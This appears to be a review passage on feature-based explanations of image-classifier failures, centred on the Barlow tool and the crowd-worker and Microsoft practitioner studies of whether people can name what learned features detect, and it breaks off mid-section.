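# Can practitioners name what a learned feature detects? Human tests of feature-based explanations of image-classifier failures

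## What is a feature-based explanation of a classifier's failures?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numerical settings of those layers until the network gives mostly the right labels to a large set of pictures that people have labelled. Much research in this field uses ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, from goldfish to trailer truck, and about 1,300 training images per class.

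Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers. A feature is one of these numbers, and its activation is the value it takes on a given image. Features have positions in the list but no names, because they are learned in training rather than chosen by a designer. Still, many have high activations on images that share something a person can recognise, such as a dog's nose or a stretch of water. A feature-based explanation of failures consists of a rule and a set of pictures. The rule might be that the classifier mislabels purses more often when feature 1456 is low, and the pictures let a person work out what feature 1456 detects.

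### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly. Because accuracy is an average, it can be high even when the classifier does badly on one group of images. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and it labeled 87% of 22,281 test images correctly. An algorithm then sorted those images into 15 groups. In one group, accuracy was 61%, because the network had labeled nearly every image as showing an enlarged heart, whether or not it did. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gave such unnoticed subsets the name "hidden stratification" and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically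 important subsets.

The obvious way to look for weak groups is to split the test set by recorded attributes such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray. Bissoto and colleagues did this too, and the worst group they found that way still had an accuracy of 80%. When they tried to describe their 15 discovered groups from the same records, they had to put "unknown" in the description of seven. So an algorithm can find a group on which a classifier fails without identifying what the images in it have in common.

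### How Barlow works

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) presented Barlow, a tool that takes its descriptive categories from a neural network instead of from human records. The researchers argued that human records are slow and expensive to collect, and that the visual attributes that matter to a network can be very different from the ones people think to write down. They named the tool after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow and modelled it on fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering.

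Barlow starts by running every image through a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, and recording the activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. This gives 2,048 features per image. The network is a robust model: its training made it withstand small adversarial changes to its input. Ordinary training lowers the network's average loss, a measure of error, on the images as they are. Robust training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

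$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\rho} \ell(h_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its true label, $h_\theta$ is the network with settings $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The altered image $x'$ may be at most a distance $\rho$ from $x$, and $\rho$ is 3 for Barlow's network.

A robust model is used because it allows direct visualisation of what a feature responds to, as *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) found. When an algorithm alters an image to raise one feature of a standard network, the result looks mostly like noise to people. A later test with people only partly supports the use of robust models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), crowd workers saw reference pictures for a feature and chose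 which of two new images activated it more. Synthetic reference pictures helped significantly more when they came from a robust ResNet-50 than from a standard one, but real photographs that strongly activate the feature were still far more helpful.

Once it has the features, Barlow analyses one grouping of images at a time. A label grouping holds all images whose true label is, say, "goldfish", and its errors are the images the classifier called something else. A prediction grouping holds all images the classifier called "goldfish", and its errors are the images with a different true label.

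Three quantities describe how errors spread over a grouping. The error rate (ER) of any set of images is the fraction that the classifier gets wrong. The error coverage (EC) of a set is the fraction of all the errors that fall inside it. The base error rate (BER) is the error rate of the full set of images. Singla and colleagues define the full set as an entire benchmark, but in their class-by-class results it is the single grouping under study. A useful cluster has both a high error rate and a high coverage, because an engineer learns very little from a cluster of three images, even if the classifier gets all three wrong.

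Next comes the choice of features. For each of the 2,048, Barlow computes the mutual information with failure,

$$I(F;E) = H(E) - H(E\mid F),$$

where $E$ is 1 if the classifier got the image wrong and 0 if not, and $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which knowing the feature's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the classifier failed. Barlow keeps the 20 features with the highest values and trains a decision tree on them to predict failure. The tree is a short series of questions of the form "is feature $j$ below the threshold $t$?", at most three in a row, because people can keep only a few conditions in mind at once. Every image ends up in one of the tree's endpoints, or leaves. A leaf counts as a failure cluster if its error rate exceeds the base rate by a set margin and its coverage exceeds a set minimum. In the experiments the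 margin was 10 percentage points and the minimum 20% of errors.

To rate a whole tree, Singla and colleagues use the average leaf error rate, which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

$$\mathrm{ALER} = \sum_{\text{leaves } l} \mathrm{ER}(l)\times \mathrm{EC}(l)$$

Since the coverages add up to 1, ALER is a weighted average of the leaf error rates, so at least one leaf must have an error rate as high as ALER. They rank the leaves by importance value, the product of a leaf's coverage and its error rate. The margin by which ALER exceeds the base error rate matters most. It equals the variance of the leaf error rates (with leaves weighted by size) divided by the base error rate, so it is zero when every leaf has the same error rate.

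In the last step, Barlow illustrates each feature on which the tree splits with its six most activating images, the ones in the dataset on which the feature takes its highest values. These images are often ambiguous on their own. In one example from the paper, they all contain sky, water and ground, any of which could be activating the feature. Barlow therefore adds a heatmap to each image. A penultimate-layer feature in a ResNet-50 is the average of a small grid of values laid over the image, and the heatmap is that grid, rescaled and stretched to the image's size. In the example, the heatmap highlights the ground.

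Heatmaps for the same feature can also highlight different things. For one feature whose top images show monkeys, the highlighted part is the body in one picture, the tail in the next and the face in a third. The feature attack is meant for such cases. It starts from one of the images that most activate the feature and alters it over 500 small steps to increase the activation. In the monkey example, limbs and tails on a green background became more prominent, and Singla and colleagues concluded that the feature detects those.

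### The purse example

The paper's main example uses a standard ResNet-50 and the ImageNet training images labeled "purse". Singla and colleagues used training images because the validation set has only 50 per class, too few to contain many failures. The classifier mislabels 30.85% of the purse images. The tree splits these images once, by whether feature 1456 is below 0.3641. The images below that threshold have an error rate of 41.79% and account for 64.09% of all the purse errors.

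The published figures do not include the cluster's size, but it can be calculated from them. The classifier gets 30.85% of all purse images wrong, and 64.09% of those errors are in the cluster, so the errors in the cluster make up $0.6409 \times 0.3085 = 0.1977$ of all purse images. The error rate inside the cluster is 41.79%, so the cluster contains $0.1977/0.4179$, or about 47%, of the purse images. The other 53% contain the remaining 35.91% of the errors, so their error rate is $0.3591 \times 0.3085 / 0.527$, or about 21%.

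| Purse images | Share of images | Error rate | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1456 below 0.3641 | 47.3% | 41.79% | 64.09% |
| Feature 1456 at or above 0.3641 | 52.7% | 21.0% | 35.91% |
| All | 100% | 30.85% | 100% |

These values reproduce the published average leaf error rate: $0.4179 \times 0.6409 + 0.210 \times 0.3591 = 0.2678 + 0.0755 = 0.3433$. In a class of 1,300 purse images, about 615 would fall in the cluster, with 257 misclassified, and about 685 would fall outside it, with 144 misclassified.

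Singla and colleagues report an error increase of 10.94%, meaning percentage points above the base rate. This understates the contrast, because the base rate already includes the cluster. The error rate doubles from one side of the threshold to the other. For a class of 1,300 images, that gap is about eight standard errors, too wide to be a chance result of searching 2,048 features.

The rule is a weak predictor of which purse images the classifier will get wrong, though. The classifier still gets 58% of the images in the cluster right, and knowing which side of the threshold an image lies on lowers the uncertainty about failure from 0.89 bits to 0.85. Because both leaves have error rates under one half, a tree used to predict the outcome for each image would always predict success and never catch a failure. The paper therefore uses ALER instead of accuracy and the other usual scores for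 decision trees. The rules are meant to guide an engineer to where errors concentrate.

The purse cluster only narrowly exceeds the 10-point margin. For the standard ResNet-50, Singla and colleagues found that the top-ranked leaf of a one-question tree qualified as a failure cluster in 59.6% of the 1,000 label groupings and in 21.1% of the prediction groupings. With up to three questions, the shares rose to 90.0% and 64.9%, but a person may then have to make sense of three features at once.

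### From a feature number to a word

Everything so far is automatic, and the result for purses is "feature 1456 < 0.3641". Someone then has to look at the pictures and name the feature, in this case "buckle". The paper's results list these names in a column headed "Feature name (from visualization)". Other entries are "water", "greenery", "handle", "fluffy cream color/texture" (for lotion) and "brown color, green background" (for the titi, a monkey). An engineer could go and photograph some of these things, but other entries are closer to a list of what is visible.

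This step is needed only for images. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard offers a similar decision tree, and *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes how the tree picks out groups with error rates above the overall rate. In an example from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Mitigations and Tracker*, the error rate rises from 21.1% to 38.9% for married people. The data in that example is a table, and the column had a name before anyone trained a model.

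Reading "feature 1456 < 0.3641" as "no buckle" requires inferring that the feature detects buckles, rather than shiny metal or the flap that a buckle closes, and that a low activation means the buckle is missing. The visualisations provide evidence only about the first inference, because they show the images with the highest activation, while the cluster consists of images with low activation. Because the feature is an average over a grid, a buckle that takes up little of the picture might also produce a low activation. Singla and colleagues looked at randomly chosen failures from the cluster and saw no buckle in any of them. But they did not show the purses in the cluster that the classifier got right, so a reader cannot tell from their pictures whether missing buckles are common throughout the cluster or mainly among its failures.

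The name given to a feature matters because engineers act on it. For purses, Singla and colleagues propose masking the buckles in the training images. For monasteries, where errors rise when a "greenery" feature is low, they propose adding photographs with more varied backgrounds. If the name is wrong, engineers will work on the wrong images. The researchers therefore tested whether other people could describe the features, first with crowd workers and then with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft.

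A person also has to judge what kind of failure the rule points to. Singla and colleagues distinguish spurious features, which tend to occur with a class but are not part of the object, from overemphasised ones, which are part of the object but which the classifier relies on too heavily. They count the greenery around monasteries as spurious and the buckle as overemphasised. Barlow does not make this distinction. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a follow-up, put the question to crowd workers for 1,160 class-feature pairs. For 160 of those pairs, the majority placed the feature in the background or on a separate object.

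### Correlation, and features from another model

The purse rule shows that low activation and failure occur together, but not that the missing buckle causes the failure. Purses without buckles may also tend to be soft cloth bags, or to hang from someone's shoulder in a busy street scene, and any of these could mislead the classifier. Singla and colleagues call the feature correlated and not causal, but in the same sentence they call it important for making correct predictions, which is effectively a causal claim. One could test for causation by removing the buckle from an image of a correctly labelled purse and seeing whether the label changes, but they leave causal analysis to future work.

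A rule can also describe the presence of a feature. For the maillot, a swimsuit, the error rate rises from 65.92% to 75.64% when the "water" feature is above its threshold.

The rule may also use a feature that the classifier lacks. Feature 1456, the buckle feature, belongs to the robust ResNet-50, while the purse errors are those of a standard ResNet-50 with its own features. Singla and colleagues write that in such cases the features are attributes of the data and need not be part of what the analysed model computes. When they analysed the robust model's own errors on purses, the top feature was a different one, number 486, which they named "strings". The rules also fit better when the same network supplies the features and makes the errors. One-question trees on label groupings gave a failure cluster for 97.7% of classes with the robust model, against 59.6% with the standard one.

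Later researchers have raised this objection to other tools. Many of these tools search for slices, which are coherent groups of images that the classifier often gets wrong, and have a separate language model describe each one. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue that such descriptions are disconnected from the analysed model and may mislead. Their own method works only on the minority of classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts and then derive the label from them, so the names exist from the outset.

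In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) instead take the features from the model under analysis. They study networks such as CLIP, which matches images with text. To get the features, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the first one's activations as a few active features out of many (here 49,152), in the hope that each stands for one concept. Their tool uses these features to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. Like Barlow's, the features have no names, so Ma and colleagues look at the ten images that activate a feature most to find out what it stands for.

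## Can crowd workers describe the features?

The researchers chose the feature names in Barlow's results themselves. For the first test with other people, Singla and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

### The tasks

The researchers ranked the ImageNet classes by the robust ResNet-50's error rate and took 20 classes each from the top, middle and bottom. They did this separately for label groupings and prediction groupings, for a total of 120 groupings. For each grouping, they picked the ten features with the highest mutual information with failure, half as many as Barlow passes to its decision tree. The workers therefore saw the kind of feature an engineer would see when using Barlow, rather than a random sample of the network's 2,048 features.

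The study used 1,200 visualisations, but they may show fewer than 1,200 different features because one feature can matter for several classes. For example, feature 404, which the researchers named "dog nose", appears in their results for both French bulldogs and boxers. Five workers judged each visualisation, except for 29 that only four judged. In all, 312 people gave 5,971 answers. They earned 50 cents per task and about $12 an hour, which implies about two and a half minutes per task.

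Each task showed the most activating images, the heatmaps and the feature attacks. Workers described the feature in at most three words and then in at most 15. They rated how easy the feature was to understand and how confident they were in their answer. Finally, they said which of the three views had been most useful.

### Ease and confidence

For more than 800 of the 1,200 features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3 out of 5. Singla and colleagues take this as evidence that workers can describe a large number of features. But up to a third of the features did not meet this threshold. The threshold is also low, since a feature passes if four workers answer 3 and one answers 4.

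A bigger problem is that the ratings measure how the task felt to the worker. A worker who sees several photographs of dogs with the heatmap over the head can easily and confidently write "dog's head", even if the feature responds to dark fur or eyes.

The paper also reports that a majority of workers answered "None" for only 11 features (0.92%). This doesn't show that workers could describe the rest, because "None" was an answer to the fifth question, which asked which view was most useful. The other reported answers were the heatmap, the feature attack, or both. A worker can find the heatmap more useful than the feature attack and still not know what the feature detects. A worker who understood the feature from the plain photographs might also have answered "None".

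The figure is also small partly because a feature counted only if a majority of its workers, at least three, answered "None". About 420 answers, or 7% of the total, were "None". If these had been spread across the features at random, only about four features would have reached a majority. In fact 11 did, so some features drew more "None" answers than others, but the low percentage is still weak evidence that workers understood the remaining 99%.

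### How the agreement score works

If a feature has a clear meaning, different people should describe it in similar ways. Singla and colleagues measured this with Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Their version had learned its vectors from Google News articles. They dropped words like "the" and "of" and averaged the vectors of the remaining words in each description. The agreement on a feature is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of workers:

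$$A = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

Here $v_i$ is the averaged vector of worker $i$'s description and $n$ is the number of workers. Five workers make ten pairs. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Near-synonyms, such as "digit" and "number", raise this score but would not raise a count of shared words.

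Agreement was higher for the long descriptions than for the short ones. The extra words may have helped workers convey the same idea, but some of the increase would probably occur even if they hadn't. Word vectors tend to share a component, which becomes more dominant as more words are averaged. Longer descriptions also leave room to mention the animal or object that everyone can see, so two workers may partly agree because both mention a dog, even if one describes the feature as its fur and the other as its eyes.

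Singla and colleagues give no baseline score for descriptions of unrelated features, so we can't tell whether a value of 0.4 is high or low. A later result suggests that this baseline matters. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), crowd workers took a short qualification test and then described features from seven networks, with three workers per feature. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) used these descriptions as the standard for judging automatic methods. Labeling every feature "depictions" produced a better similarity score than any method's explanations. The paper suggests this happened because the workers disagreed so much that a generic word came closest to all their descriptions.

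### Easy and difficult features

The paper's appendix gives five examples that workers found easy to describe and five that they found difficult. The table shows the workers' short answers and the agreement on the short and long descriptions.

| Class | Workers' rating | Sample descriptions | Agreement, short | Agreement, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malinois (a dog) | Easy | black fur; Canid eyes; facial fur; black and white; head region | 0.34 | 0.46 |
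| Greenhouse | Easy | plant; colorful flowers; leafy greens; bunch of plants; plant | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Garden spider | Easy | branching forms; shoes; body of creature; exotic arachnid; black color | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Scuba diver | Easy | tube or human; glowing faces; black; monkey-like; square face | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Sea cucumber | Easy | spots; rainbow; tubular sea creature; Tube; Tubular organism belly | 0.27 | 0.41 |
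| White shark | Difficult | structure; high contrast lines; Psychedelic colors; triangle | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Hermit crab | Difficult | creature body; Shells; protruded or snug-fitting; video game; hard shell | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Goldfinch | Difficult | flying yellow being; rock; yellow spot; circular feathered body | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Rock beauty (a fish) | Difficult | edge; cave; nan; arrow shaped; rectangle | 0.22 | 0.49 |
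| Pole | Difficult | long wooden beam; cube shapes; cells; rainbow hued circle; long pillars | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Mean agreement on long descriptions is 0.42 for both the easy and the difficult features. On short descriptions, it is 0.24 for the easy features and 0.21 for the difficult ones. Singla and colleagues consider agreement above 0.45 fairly high, and two features in each set reach that level. In these examples, then, workers did not agree much more on the features they found easy than on those they found difficult.

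Only the greenhouse feature drew answers that an engineer could use without much further thought. The malinois answers all fit a dog's head, but someone relying on "black fur" would collect different photographs from someone relying on "Canid eyes". For the spider, answers from workers who found the task easy included both "shoes" and "exotic arachnid". Some answers, such as "Psychedelic colors" and "rainbow hued circle", may describe the strange colours that the feature attack adds to an image rather than anything in the original photographs.

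The scores do not always match the words either. Three of the five scuba diver answers suggest a face ("glowing faces", "square face" and perhaps "monkey-like"), yet the short descriptions score exactly 0.0. "Face" and "faces" have similar vectors, so an average of exactly zero looks more like a fault in the calculation, perhaps in how it handles missing words, than total disagreement. The rock beauty answers have almost nothing in common, and one, "nan", is probably computer code for an empty field, yet that feature has the second-highest agreement of the ten on long descriptions.

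The researchers chose these ten examples from 1,200, and the appendix gives no rule for how they chose them. Ease and agreement could still be correlated across the whole set. Singla and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, so other researchers can check this.

### What the design leaves open

All of the features in the crowd study came from the robust model, so the study did not test whether people can interpret a robust model's features better than a standard model's. Singla and colleagues made that comparison themselves for the five classes on which the standard model failed most often, including water jugs and horned vipers. They judged the robust features to be significantly more interpretable and left a test with other people to future research. A review article, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), had already called for extensive experiments with human subjects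 on whether robust models match human vision. Zimmermann and colleagues later tested the comparison with other people, but their participants did not have to describe anything in words.

The study also had no control condition. People are good at finding something in common among six pictures, so workers may have described patterns that were not there. Including some tasks with randomly chosen images and random heatmaps would have shown how often workers do this and how confident they are when they do.

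Most importantly, nobody checked whether the descriptions were true. One test would be to give a worker's description to a second person, ask which new images fit it, and compare the answers with the feature's activations. Even perfect agreement among the five workers could not replace this test. If every image shows a bird on a branch and the heatmap covers both, all five may write "bird" for a feature that detects branches.

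*Salient ImageNet* later partly checked whether the attribute a person sees in a feature's top images also appears in other images. For each of its 160 spurious features, the researchers selected the 65 images of the class with the highest activations and showed workers the top five and bottom five of these, with heatmaps. For 152 of the features (95%), most workers said that the heatmaps focused on the same visual attribute in both groups. This is good evidence that what a person sees in five images usually holds for the next 60. But the workers judged only whether the two groups matched, which doesn't show that anyone's name for the feature is correct. All 65 images were also in the top 5% of their class by activation, whereas most of Barlow's failure clusters consist of images that activate the feature weakly.

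Singla and colleagues argue that their results are probably a lower bound on how well the visualisations would work for engineers, because crowd workers do not routinely inspect models in this way. This is plausible for the descriptions, since an engineer knows what a heatmap is and has a reason to spend more than two and a half minutes on a feature. It is less convincing for the ratings of ease and confidence, on which the main result depends. An engineer who has seen many misleading explanations might write a better description than a crowd worker but be less confident in it.

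### A crowd study without heatmaps

In the same year, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, also asked Mechanical Turk workers to name what a feature detects. They started from the last layer of a classifier, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of all 2,048 features. A person cannot inspect that many, so they retrained this layer with a penalty on the weights $\beta$:

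$$\min_\beta\; L(\beta)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big)$$

$L$ is the classifier's loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two parts. The $\|\beta\|_1$ part, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to exactly zero. In the resulting sparse layer, 20 to 30 features per class are enough for ImageNet. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

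For the naming task, Wong and colleagues used this standard network, once with its original layer and once with the sparse one. They drew 1,000 pairs of classes from each version, choosing pairs in which one feature had a substantial weight for both classes. One pair was marimbas and ice lollies. Workers saw six photographs, three from each class, that most activated the feature within that class, with the class names above them. They said whether the six images had a prominent pattern in common, how confident they were, and what the pattern was. They also judged, for each class, whether the pattern was part of the object or of its surroundings.

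Pairing two classes helps narrow down what a feature might detect, partly as heatmaps do in Barlow, because marimbas and ice lollies have less in common than six photographs of marimbas. *Salient ImageNet* criticises the method because nothing in the images is highlighted, and pictures from different classes can still share several attributes. However, workers could answer that they saw no pattern, which makes the share of "yes" answers a more direct measure than Barlow's ratings. Five workers did each task, and a majority vote weighted by confidence decided the outcome.

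Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the original one. Both layers use the same 2,048 features and differ only in how they weight them, so how well people can describe features depends on which ones a tool selects. Barlow selects features by their mutual information with failure, and its crowd study did not compare this with any other method. The majority vote, however, counted whether workers saw a pattern, not whether they saw the same one. Workers most often named colours and shapes, which the instructions may have encouraged by giving "red color" as an example.

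Wong and colleagues also ran two tests that had a control or a right answer. Both used a robust ResNet-50 and synthetic images of what each feature responds to. In one, workers saw five features that the model uses for an unnamed class and chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original layer; guessing would give 33.3%. Five features may not contain enough information to predict a class score that depends on 2,048, so the result for the original layer does not show that workers failed to understand the features.

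The other test used 1,330 misclassified images for which setting a single feature to zero would have corrected the label. Without seeing any labels, workers said that this feature's pattern was present in the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. The Barlow study lacked this kind of control. The comparison shows that people can see in a photograph what activated the feature behind an error, but the workers only had to recognise the pattern, not name it.

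Wong and colleagues tested a few of the names on the classifier. Workers had written "water" for a feature of the class "snorkel", and when the researchers pasted water into photographs of other things, the classifier with the sparse layer labeled them as snorkels. Adding a chain-link fence to other images changed their label to "ballplayer". Both edits support the workers' descriptions, but the researchers present them as representative examples and give no success rate for all the names workers supplied.

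## Can machine-learning practitioners describe the failure clusters?

Crowd workers only had to name a feature, but an engineer who uses Barlow must also connect that name to a group of misclassified images and decide what to do about them. Singla and colleagues studied this with 14 practitioners at Microsoft, recruited through four mailing lists on machine learning and computer vision. The supplement lists five machine-learning engineers, four researchers, three data scientists and two applied scientists. All of them had applied machine learning to images before. Nine had at least five years of experience in machine learning, and only one had less than two. The participant codes run up to P21, with seven numbers missing. The researchers do not explain the gaps, which may come from pilot sessions or cancellations.

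### The session

Each session lasted an hour and began with an explanation of how Barlow works. The researchers asked participants to imagine that their team was going to deploy a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and they had to find out where it went wrong and what to do about it. The network in the purse example was a standard model, not a robust one.

Every participant worked through two groupings. For each grouping, they saw a decision tree with two levels of questions, which can use up to three features to sort the images into up to four clusters. At each node they could see the error rate, the error coverage, the images and the visualisation of the feature that split them.

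To help participants get used to the tool, Singla and colleagues took the first grouping from a set of five whose most important features crowd workers had found easy to describe.

| First grouping | Grouped by | Robust model's error rate | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbershop | Prediction | 68.32% | 3 |
| Park bench | Label | 33.31% | 3 |
| Seat belt | Label | 33.23% | 4 |
| Steam locomotive | Label | 6.69% | 1 |
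| Tiger cat | Label | 77.15% | 3 |

For the second grouping, the researchers drew at random from the 120 in the crowd study.

### How many could describe the features

The first question was "Can you describe the cluster of images defined by this feature?" All 14 participants could describe the features of at least one grouping, and ten could do so for both, for a total of 24 successes in 28 attempts (86%).

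This figure is probably higher than engineers would achieve in everyday work, because half of the attempts were on groupings with features that crowd workers had found easy. Ten of the 14 participants described both of their groupings, so at least 71% could describe a randomly chosen one. Singla and colleagues do not say which grouping the other four failed to describe. If it was the random one each time, which seems likely, the rate for random groupings is exactly 71%.

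With so few people, even the 71% is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion from a small sample, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 10/14$, $n = 14$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 45% to 88%. It applies to practitioners in general only if these 14 are typical. They volunteered through mailing lists at one company, so they may have been more interested in such tools than most.

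The researchers also give no rule for what counted as a description. A participant who said "something with fur" and one who said "the ears of a long-haired dog" might both have been counted as successful. A tree can contain three features, and it is unclear whether someone who could describe only two passed.

Another gap is that the question was about the cluster, while the reported answer is about the features. Most of Barlow's failure clusters consist of images with low activation, so naming the feature tells a person what those images probably lack, but not what they have in common. In a two-level tree, a cluster can also depend on two features, for example a low value of one and a high value of the other.

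The four participants who failed on one grouping each reported at least one of two difficulties. Some features seemed to stand for two or more concepts, such as sky and wires, and it was hard to understand how a feature's appearance changes with its activation. In these cases, participants wanted to see more than five examples.

### Spurious or necessary?

The second question was whether the feature is necessary for the task or a spurious correlation. Singla and colleagues do not count the answers but quote a few. P12 said that one seat belt feature "looks like a hair detector" and that the model should not use it for seat belts. P17 thought the model did well on water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. P7 noticed that the model focused on a dog's face and suggested that it should also use the legs and hair. The face is part of the dog, so P7 was describing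 overemphasis rather than a spurious feature.

The supplement lists which participants saw each of the five easy groupings, so we can tell where these remarks came from. P12's seat belts were an easy grouping. P17 had started with park benches and P7 with tiger cats, so the water jugs and the dog came from the random draw. At least some participants could therefore say something specific about features that nobody had chosen for being easy. P17 also came closest to describing a cluster, by explaining when the model succeeds and so indirectly which water jugs it gets wrong.

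### The fixes they proposed

When asked what they would do about the errors, participants most often suggested collecting more data (15 times). They also proposed changing the model's architecture (12), correcting labels (9), telling users about the high error rate on such images (9) and not deploying the model at all (6), with six more answers classed as "other". Since there were only 14 participants, the counts must cover both groupings. The total of 57 is about two proposals per participant for each grouping.

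A wrong description would harm some of these fixes more than others. Collecting photographs to fill a gap requires knowing what is missing. Using a larger network does not, and someone correcting labels has to look at each image anyway.

A practitioner can describe a feature correctly and still propose a fix that may not work. P5, who had the tiger cats, wanted to check whether most of their training photographs had a green background and, if so, to collect more varied ones. This description matches the researchers' own name for the class's most important feature, "green background". But their figures for a one-question tree suggest that the check would come out negative. The robust model misclassifies 77.15% of the tiger cats in the training set. Images below the threshold on this feature have an error rate of 87.86% and contain 95.21% of the errors, so they make up $0.9521 \times 0.7715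 / 0.8786$, or about 84%, of the class. Unless the feature needs a great deal of green to exceed the threshold, the training set already has about 1,090 tiger cats without a green background, and the model misclassifies most of them. Adding more may not help much. ImageNet also has a separate class for tabby cats, so confusion between the two similar labels is another possible cause, and it would need a different fix.

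P5 proposed to check before collecting any data, and the images in each node were available to inspect. An engineer who started taking new photos based only on the description "green background" would have skipped this important check.

### How satisfied they were

At the end, participants filled in a survey in private. Ten strongly agreed that they had learned something new from the method, and the other four agreed. Two strongly agreed that the features were easy to understand, seven agreed and five slightly agreed.

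Nobody disagreed with that last statement, although four of the 14 had just failed to describe the features of a grouping. The rating therefore did not separate those who could describe both groupings from those who could not. The question is also awkward to answer honestly when colleagues ask it, and four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, while the fifth was an intern there.

Nobody checked whether the descriptions were correct or carried out the fixes to see whether errors fell. The study also had no comparison group. An experienced engineer who looked through a hundred misclassified tiger cat images without Barlow might also have recommended more varied photographs.

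### Practitioners looking for planted faults

Researchers can test whether practitioners are right by giving them a model with known faults. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, trained a classifier for ten species of birds and deliberately introduced faults. For instance, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other species had one, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. The training photographs of pine grosbeaks showed only red males, so the model failed on the yellow females.

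Eighteen practitioners each spent an hour with the model. Six had little or no experience with computer vision, and seven had at least four years of it. Their interface showed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced one prediction, and features already described in words. Crowd workers supplied the words by annotating saliency maps, and an algorithm then looked for terms, or combinations of terms, that were associated with particular predictions. Participants could read "cactus" in a list next to "gila woodpecker", whereas Barlow's users have to come up with the word themselves.

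Participants earned one point for a fault with a suitable fix and half a point for a well-described fault without one. They found 3.5 faults with fixes on average, and the best found seven. About two-thirds of participants identified faults successfully. This is close to the share who described both groupings in Barlow's study, but the standard was stricter because the researchers knew the right answers. However, the researchers also helped participants. After letting them explore freely, they discussed four particular failures with everyone. They also excluded from the plotted results three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults, on the grounds that these people approached the task in a way the interface did not support.

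Some participants formed a hypothesis from very few images, did not verify it, and then proposed a fix for a fault that did not exist. One decided from a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour for most species, then took images of other species as confirmation. Others assumed that whatever the model used in correct predictions must be relevant and whatever it used in wrong ones must be irrelevant. Barlow users could easily make the same assumption when they have to judge whether a feature is spurious.

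Participants also rarely thought of cases in which the model is right for the wrong reason, unless someone prompted them. For example, the model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which worked because the test photographs had water too. Barlow would not help with such a case, because it looks for features that separate errors from correct predictions, and the model makes few errors here.

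### What practitioners do without such a tool

Checking a hypothesis was even rarer when practitioners described their own way of working. In *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), 18 practitioners explained in interviews how they would decide whether to deploy a classifier that tells blind people which room they are in. They had an accuracy figure, a table of which rooms the model confused, and example photographs.

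The practitioners' hypotheses would fit well into Barlow's categories. They suspected that the model used irrelevant features, such as a sink to recognise a living room, put too much weight on relevant ones, or failed when an expected object was missing. Barlow therefore offers a kind of explanation that practitioners already look for. But only three of the 18 tested their hypotheses directly, by finding or editing images to isolate the suspected feature. One practitioner would mask everything in a kitchen that wasn't white and see whether the model became more certain. Most of the others changed the data or the model and checked whether performance improved. This can take much longer, and an improvement does not prove that the hypothesis was right.

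Balayn and colleagues list Barlow among the research tools that could help with this work, but participants typically mentioned none of these tools. They named almost no explanations other than saliency maps. Several experienced practitioners looked at images only after trying other architectures and training settings, and one called looking at the images "the last step". The Microsoft participants spent an hour looking at pictures of single features, which is unusual for their profession.

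### Describing a model and making decisions about it

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether good descriptions lead to better decisions. The 43 participants, who all had some experience in machine learning, compared two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one of the models on wrongly labelled images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. After studying 32 examples, participants saw 12 new images and said which model was more likely to be right about each.

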